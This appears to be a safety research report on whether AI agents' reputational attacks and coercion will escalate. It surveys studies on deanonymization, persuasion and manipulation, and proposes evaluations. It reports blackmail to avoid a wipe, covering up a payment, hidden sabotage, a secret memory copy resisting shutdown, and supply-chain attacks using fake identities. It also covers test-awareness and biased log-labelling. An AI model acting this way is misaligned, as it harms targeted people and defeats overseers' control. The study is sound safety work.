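An attack can draw on three separate abilities: finding out about the target, persuading an audience that a claim is true, and pressuring the target to give in. The evidence on pressuring the target is by far the weakest.

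### Finding out about the target

MJ Rathbun's target used his own name in public. An agent could learn more about most people by finding the accounts they thought were anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's comments, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. Given the summary and web search, an agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong person in 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

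These users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. The same method did worse on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. It apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

Lermen and colleagues point out that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at a much lower cost. That further weakens the protection obscurity once gave people. About one in ten of the names the agent gave for Hacker News users was wrong, so an attacker relying on this method would sometimes blame a person for things somebody else wrote.

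An agent can often find its target's contact details too. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a system of agents that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

### Persuading an audience

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

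The human persuaders were experienced. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group. For each comparison, we calculated the AI's figure by adding its lead over the human group to that group's effect.

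| Persuaders | Number | Shift in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. No individual human did better than the AI average.

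The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied. If the same holds for claims about a person, an agent that makes up details will be nearly as persuasive to readers who don't check them.

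The speed advantage probably matters less for a published post. Given a few hours, a human can fill a blog post with as many claims as an AI can, so the AI's post might be no more persuasive than a determined human's, though it would take less work to produce. The AI would keep its advantage in a live argument or private messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which appeared before these experiments, found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. But results varied widely between studies, perhaps partly because the degree of interaction differed.

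The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

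Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months after the donation test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

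### Does personalisation help?

In these experiments the AI could respond to what each person wrote, but the paper's main text does not mention giving it personal data about them. In the policy conversations it was told to supply information, and in the donation test it was told to explain what a donation would achieve. The persuaders and participants were strangers.

Other researchers have tested personal data directly, with mixed results. *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, from PsyPost, describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. Some of their opponents were given basic facts about them, such as age, gender and education. According to *AI's new power of persuasion*, from the Swiss university EPFL, when GPT-4 had this information, the people debating it had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's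 view than people who debated humans. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was much smaller.

The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports on a far larger study, with nearly 77,000 British participants, which found that personalisation mattered much less than the amount of information. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. An agent that misjudges its reader might therefore do better with a generic message.

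All of these studies tailored messages to the reader. A reputational attack can also use personal facts about the accused. A correct detail about where someone works or what they once wrote could make a false claim about them look well researched. This seems likely to make the attack more persuasive, but none of these studies measured it.

### Pressing the target to give way

Phishing tests come closest to measuring this ability because they record whether a message gets a chosen person to act. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), AI tools researched recipients and wrote emails to them without human help. 54% of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group of ordinary phishing emails. Newer models may do better, but the more recent evidence is less direct.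 *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had models write emails based on people's public social media posts. These emails scored between 75% and 92% for personalisation, compared with 8.6% for real targeted phishing emails, but a high score doesn't prove that anyone would click. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which changing a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

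Phishing is also a poor guide to threats, because it relies on the victim not noticing anything wrong, while a threat works only if the victim understands it and decides that giving in would be less harmful than resisting.

Google DeepMind researchers ran the largest test of manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro try to steer people's choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. The 10,101 participants were in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal that was told not to deceive. A third read one-sided information cards instead.

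In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and 8.8% when not. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. Manipulation worked best in finance and worst in health. In health, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

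Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change, while disparaging others correlated with more. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Still, the results suggest that an agent that tries to frighten people might be less effective than one that disparages someone else.

The study excludes coercion, which it defines as forcibly restricting a person's choices. It also notes that researchers can't ethically inflict real harm on participants, which is presumably why nobody has measured how often people give in to an AI's threats. The rise in sextortion suggests that criminals find even crude threats worthwhile, so how well an agent can pressure someone may depend more on what it has found than on how well it writes.

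### What developers check before release

Some developers test for manipulation before they release a model. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. A model at this level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The company also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and it did not reach the alert threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation.

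These thresholds would probably miss a model that was good at reputational attacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse that could cause large-scale harm, and ruining one volunteer's reputation would not qualify. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes the threshold as covering changes to beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations with an AI, which would exclude the effect on readers of an agent's blog post about someone else.

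More capable models are often more manipulative, but not always. *CogManip* (2026) measured how manipulatively 13 models behaved in long conversations. Four of the five that ranked highest on a general leaderboard were also the most manipulative, and GPT-5.4 was the exception. Refusals also vary by developer. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT and Claude attempted harmful persuasion less often than before, while Gemini attempted it more often.

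### Why the scores could mislead

The persuasion experiments may make attacks look more dangerous than they are. Participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid to finish it, whereas most people would close an angry post after a few seconds. Participants also heard only one side, but the target of a public attack can reply. The arguments were about policies, for which true and relevant facts are easy to find, while an agent inventing misconduct has no such facts to cite. The stakes were low, and the effects mostly faded.

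The fading of a persuasive effect offers limited protection, because people may act on an accusation before it fades. An employer choosing between two applicants may read an accusation against one and reject them that afternoon. It doesn't help that applicant if the employer has forgotten the accusation ten months later. The post can also stay online and influence the next employer.

There are other reasons to think the tests understate the danger. Each conversation stood alone, while an agent can write to the same person every day for a month. The persuaders did not use private information about the person under discussion or invent witnesses, as the AISI agent did when its second account vouched for its code. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was also somewhat larger among participants who knew little about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among the better informed), and readers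 of an accusation against a private individual usually know nothing about that person.

*Tailored Truths* (2025) tested deception directly by having models use personal details, fabricated statistics or both in debates with people. But a fabricated statistic about a policy differs from a fabricated claim about a person, which readers can't judge from general knowledge.

### A test for false accusations

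This report proposes a test that would fill the gap without harming anyone. Researchers would invent 40 people and write a file of emails, work records and web pages about each. The files would stay on a closed website, under names that match nobody the researchers can find. Each file would have two versions, and the same accusation would be true in one and false in the other. If the accusation were that someone took credit for a colleague's work, for example, one version would show that they did, and the other would show that the colleague did none of the work credited to them.

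The rest of the design would be as follows:

- **Writers.** The model reads the file and writes the most convincing accusation it can. Paid human writers get the same file, the same charge and a full day, but no AI. Researchers reuse the human texts in every later round.
- **Readers.** Each reader judges one accusation. They know from the start that everyone in the study is fictional and that some of the charges are false. Half have two minutes to decide, and the other half have fifteen minutes and access to the file.
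- **Measures.** Readers estimate the probability that the charge is true, then decide whether to shortlist the accused for a job. They earn a bonus for judging the case correctly, and researchers ask them again a week later.
- **Repetition.** Researchers run the test on every major new model from several developers, including open-weight models.

A further version could let the model write two supporting statements under invented names, to measure how much false witnesses add.

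Readers who expect falsehoods will be more suspicious than people browsing the internet, so the scores would understate how many people believe such accusations in ordinary life. Comparisons between models would still be useful. If readers refuse to shortlist 30% of falsely accused people, detecting a rise to 40% takes about 281 readers per model in each group, under the same conventions as the earlier calculations. More readers would be needed if some charges are much easier to believe than others.

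Researchers should publish the scores but keep the most effective texts private. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations, partly because the full set records what worked and someone could use it to train a more persuasive model.

### What each trajectory predicts

Readers who have time to check an accusation provide the best evidence of whether attacks are escalating or self-limiting. Hurried readers may believe better-written accusations in either case, because models are improving in both. The invented figures below show the average probability that readers assign to an accusation being true.

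| Charge and reader | First model | Later model, if attacks are escalating | Later model, if they are self-limiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, two minutes | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| False, time to check | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| True, time to check | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **Gap between true and false, with checking** | **40 points** | **25 points** | **55 points** |

Under escalation, the gap shrinks because each new model is better at writing false charges that readers still believe after checking the records. Under self-limitation, it widens as readers learn which signs to look for. The reused human texts help show whether readers or models have changed. If readers also become less likely to believe the false charges written by humans, the readers have changed, while a shift in only the models' scores means the models have.

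A flat score would be ambiguous, because harm could still grow with the number of agents.

The existing results barely help distinguish escalating from self-limiting attacks. Models would probably have beaten the debaters in either case, since that result reflects how capable they already are. DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro was no more effective at manipulation than earlier models, which slightly favours self-limitation, but the finding covers only one developer and one generation.

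Persuasion in conversation may also level off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, persuasion rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The AI gained 4.2 points by going from 12 claims to 37. If that pattern holds, gaining another 4.2 would take about 114 claims in a single conversation, more than most people would read. A model could escape this limit by making better claims instead of more claims, and an obvious source for these would be private information about the target.

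## How often do models choose to attack or coerce someone?

Nobody has measured how often AI agents attack people in ordinary use, and test results conflict. Recent Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in the best-known test of coercion. In another test, each new OpenAI model carried out more unrequested attacks than the one before.

Researchers distinguish a model's propensity, which is how often it does something harmful without being told to, from its capability, which is what it can do when someone makes it try. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an older model attacks the other person in 2% of its disputes, and one attack in ten succeeds. That makes two successful attacks per 1,000 disputes. If its successor's attacks succeed twice as often, but it attacks in only 0.5% of disputes, that makes one per 1,000. The more capable model carries out half as many successful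 attacks per dispute, and fewer in total unless the number of disputes at least doubles.

This only works for attacks that agents start by themselves. When a human orders the attack, what matters is how often the model obeys.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's published transcripts show how its 2025 blackmail test worked. In one version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Company emails revealed that the new leadership had other priorities and was about to wipe the model. They also revealed that Kyle, the man in charge of the wipe, was having an affair. The model could send emails but had no access to other systems. When it chose blackmail, it often admitted that this was ethically doubtful but argued that the stakes were high. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and the study found harmful behaviour in models from across the industry.

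The test leaves the model few other ways to pursue its goal. A colleague has already objected to the wipe and failed, time is short, and the compromising material is in the inbox. This is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast for ordinary agents, and it fits the finding that blackmail almost disappeared when models had an outside channel for raising problems. But the model could always accept the decision, as can an agent whose code has been turned down. After further training, Claude listed five options in the same situation and chose to comply.

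Anthropic thinks the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Persona files often rename an agent, so they might weaken its safety training even if they contain nothing hostile.

### What training changed

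Anthropic blames the misbehaviour on gaps in its safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. It tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted similar temptations lowered the rate of harmful choices only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the harmful option was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on examples of the model advising users who faced ethical dilemmas worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though the model in those examples was not tempted itself. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to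 19%.

These results favour self-limitation, because a developer that tries can evidently reduce this kind of behaviour a lot without making the model less capable. But Anthropic ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models and can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations it hasn't tested. Self-limitation would also require other developers to make the effort.

### Obeying and taking the initiative

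*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested newer models in several simulated workplaces. In one, the founder of a failing startup asks the agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In another, an AI company overrules the agent's ethical objections to an experiment. In a third, company leaders tell the agent to drop its concerns about a misleading safety claim.

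The table shows how many of 20 runs ended badly for some of the models. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 are open-weight models.

| Model | Altered records to hide the payment | Interfered with the experiment | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | 1 |
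| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The open-weight models were among the most willing to help with the cover-up, but they were no more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to interfere with the experiment on their own initiative. If reputational attacks follow the same pattern, open-weight models will be more of a problem when malicious people use them than when they act on their own. Most of the models that interfered told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception, hiding its interference in 11 of its 19 cases.

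Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They searched for scenarios that would make particular models misbehave, so a low score may mean only that they didn't find one that worked. The samples are also small. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16%.

Two of their other cases are closer to a reputational attack. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro dug up a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. The other was based on the MJ Rathbun case, but the run they describe was about shutdown, and Gemini didn't attack anybody in it. It copied its memory files to a public blog repository and asked readers to preserve them. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it made a secret one.

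*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting. Six OpenClaw agents had their own email accounts and access to a chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. In one of the eleven failures the paper describes, agents spread libellous claims to each other. Another agent disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret. The agents also resisted some of the researchers, for instance by refusing to help fake an email's sender.

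The study shows that agents can pass on damaging claims, but we can't use it to estimate how often they will, because the researchers were looking for failures and humans initiated most of the agents' actions.

### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulation

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation that resembled the live incident of July 2026. The model had no access to real systems, and OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its assigned task. Astra then proposed attacking targets outside the test and chose a piece of third-party software. It wrote malicious code and created several fake identities, which it used first to win trust with harmless contributions and then to vouch for the code until the reviewer accepted it.

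Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack in this simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Some of Astra's fake accounts argued against accurate security reviews, which is an attempt to discredit someone's correct judgement, though not quite a personal attack.

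Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. MJ Rathbun's human operator gave much the same reply. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

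The 29.2% figure counts only completed attacks, so it mixes propensity with capability. GPT-5.5 may never have tried, or it may have tried and failed. AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models did, so its propensity is probably higher too. A count of attempts would be better evidence of that.

The two newer models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results could be accurate, because Astra may respect a clearly marked target but justify going further when the limits are less clear. In AISI's simulation, it sometimes argued that its attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it. One developer's score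 on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and that it sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not identify.

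Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. None of the reported failures involved attacking anyone's reputation, but the cause may be relevant. A persistent agent is useful because it looks for another way when something blocks it, but if the obstacle is a person, the agent may find that it can pressure them. Commercial demand for persistent agents could therefore make models more likely to attack or coerce people, counteracting safety training.

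The decision could point to either escalation or self-limitation. Propensity to overstep seems to have risen from one model to the next, but the developer noticed and held the model back, though only briefly. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-November, with stricter safeguards than the version AISI had tested. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's test, both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models were told to break in, so the test measured their capability and not what they would do unasked.

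### Persona files and long sessions

OpenClaw's default persona file includes the instruction to "be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)", according to the copy in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). Either the operator or the agent can delete that line. Nobody seems to have measured how much a combative persona file increases attacks on people, but several experiments have measured something similar.

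Anthropic found that telling a model to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" made it misbehave more often. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for a pattern of activity inside models that distinguishes the default helpful assistant from other characters. The researchers assigned models 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further a role moved the model from the assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52, which would explain roughly 15–27% of the variation. The type of character also matters, since models complied more often as a demon than as an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

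Long sessions can change a model's character without any edit to its files. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 models from ten organisations during long coding sessions. Some drifted from their usual manner almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly changed. Condensing the session's history didn't reliably restore their usual manner. But the drift mostly affected tone and how the models described themselves, so the study doesn't show that agents that sound tired become vindictive.

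An edit to an agent's self-description may keep affecting its behaviour after the edit is undone. In a small experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original text. The agent kept much of its decisive behaviour, presumably because of the memories. An operator who finds that an agent has written something hostile into its persona file might therefore need to clear the agent's memory as well as restore the file.

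*MicroVerse* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own identity profiles, points out that a change in an agent's persona file doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Reading the file therefore isn't enough to assess the agent. Researchers have to test the agent again after the file changes, as *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) recommends.

The simulated dispute proposed earlier could measure this directly. Researchers could run each model with the default persona file, with a combative one, and with one that an agent had edited over several weeks. If 2% of runs with the default file led to an attack, detecting a rise to 6% would take about 296 runs with each file, using the same conventions as before.

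### When the model knows it is a test

A falling attack rate in tests may only mean that models have become better at recognising them. For example, a model that attacks in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does, will attack in 8% of tests if it recognises 20% of them. A successor that behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests will attack in only 1%.

There is good evidence that this evaluation awareness affects behaviour. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Claude Opus 4's rate was 96%, so unless the suppression was very incomplete, test recognition probably explains only a small part of the improvement between the two models. For attacks that are otherwise rare, though, a rise from 0% to 7% is very large.

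Researchers usually detect evaluation awareness by looking for remarks about it in the model's written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that this gives only a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

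Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. In the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, while models from other developers did so in at most two runs each. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. A model may be more willing to harm people it treats as fictional, so tests can also overstate how often it would harm real people.

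### Checking the scores against real use

The best check is to compare test scores with what agents do in real work. Developers could use the log search proposed earlier to count how often an agent makes damaging claims about a named person who has rejected its work or blocked its way. That rate will probably be much lower than in artificial scenarios designed to provoke an attack, so the useful comparison is how the two rates change from one model to the next. If the test score falls but the rate in real use doesn't, the models may only be getting better at spotting tests.

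If agents had their work rejected a million times a year and retaliated once in 10,000 cases, there would be 100 attacks a year. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, such an audit would need about 30,000 rejections without an attack. Large developers may have enough logs, and Anthropic has already scanned millions of transcripts for a different kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI says it monitors everything Astra does internally, including its reasoning. However, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, even though the model scored better on OpenAI's alignment tests.

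Developers would have to use other models to read most of the logs, and those models can be biased. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction for ethical reasons. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when told that an accurate label would be used to train such refusals away. Stricter definitions reduced this to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. The researchers had chosen cases that Claude models were likely to care about, so the bias should be smaller in ordinary audits. Auditors should still avoid telling the model what its labels are for, and humans should check a sample.

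No developer can audit an open-weight model running on a private computer. For those models, researchers would have to rely on volunteers' logs or track the public activity of known agents, as proposed earlier for GitHub and Wikipedia.

### What each trajectory predicts

The table shows which results from successive models would favour each trajectory. The criteria are this report's own.

| Measurement | Favours self-limiting | Favours escalating |
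|---|---|---|
| Attempts to attack in the same test | Fall at most developers | Stay level or rise at several developers |
| Same test with signs of recognition suppressed | The fall remains | The rate returns to its old level |
| Same test with a combative persona file | Attacks remain rare | The file brings attacks back |
| Open-weight models | Improve soon after commercial ones | Stay as willing to attack as before |
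| Audits of real use | Fall along with test scores | Don't fall |

The results so far differ by developer. Anthropic's blackmail scores suggest that attacks will be self-limiting, and most of the improvement seems to remain when the models' awareness of being tested is suppressed. AISI's simulation and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest escalation, although they involve deception and overstepping limits more than attacks on people. None of these results come from audits of real disputes or tests with combative persona files, which would be much better evidence about a case like MJ Rathbun's.

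Testing GPT-6.2 Astra in the simulation where GPT-6 Astra scored 29.2% would be especially useful, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after holding back a model for overstepping its limits. If the new model scored much lower without being better at recognising a simulation, that would suggest OpenAI can reduce the behaviour when it tries.

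## How much are agents left to act alone?

AI agents complete longer tasks than they did a year ago, and people run more agents at once. Both trends give agents more chances to attack someone, but we would expect to see these trends whether attacks were escalating or self-limiting.

Autonomy has four parts that researchers can measure separately: the longest task an agent can complete, how long it actually runs without human input, how many agents have accounts and permission to publish, and how many run outside any developer's supervision.

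### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR calculates a model's time horizon by comparing it with skilled humans on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do most of its software tasks and times them. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. If *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, we can write the curve as:

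*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

The model has a one-half chance of completing a task whose length *t* equals *H*. With *H* at 16 hours and *b* at 1, it would complete 80% of four-hour tasks but only 29% of 40-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. This is roughly the curve for Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of four hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

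A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can run by itself for 16 hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete.

The time-horizon measure works only if some tasks are too hard for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). For the same reason, METR's measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours.

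*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is METR's latest update, which adds much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, so the latest figure is imprecise.

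Estimates of the doubling time also differ. The table shows what each would imply a year later, counting a work week as 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019, as of early 2025 | about 130 hours |
| 4 months | METR's chart before the November update | 320 hours |
| 3.6 months | The November update, as Faisal reports it | about 400 hours |

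The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, and the four-month figure from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the latest figure doesn't show one yet. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, but by March she thought this was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

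Some tenfold increases in AI time horizons are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and o1 (about 40 minutes) look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't account for the growth since then.

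### Why software tasks are a poor guide to smears

A person might need a day to read through a volunteer's coding history and write a thousand hostile words about it. The best models could already handle software tasks of about that length in February, so longer horizons would add little to an attack like MJ Rathbun's. Attacking more people doesn't require a longer horizon either, because the agent is repeating a short task. METR likewise counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A longer horizon should matter more for a sustained campaign, in which the agent has to adapt to how people responded the day before.

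METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike the question of whether a rumour will convince someone's employer. Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Few of METR's tasks involve other people, but an agent running a smear would have to deal with targets who reply and moderators who delete its posts.

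Agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October, the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Their 50% horizon on real tasks is therefore a few hours at most, compared with a work week on METR's tests.

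Naam estimates that agents complete 80% of real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times testers who are new to each project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the field could be as much as ten times faster. A full tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three to four times.

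Low reliability offers less protection against attacks than it does against job losses, because a failed smear costs its operator almost nothing.

### How long do agents run without anyone stepping in?

The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which measured turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became slightly shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and turns may have shortened because newcomers gave the agent easier work.

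Running time grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were learning to trust the agent with work that models could already do. Running time can therefore keep rising even if models stop improving.

As users gained experience, they also switched from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

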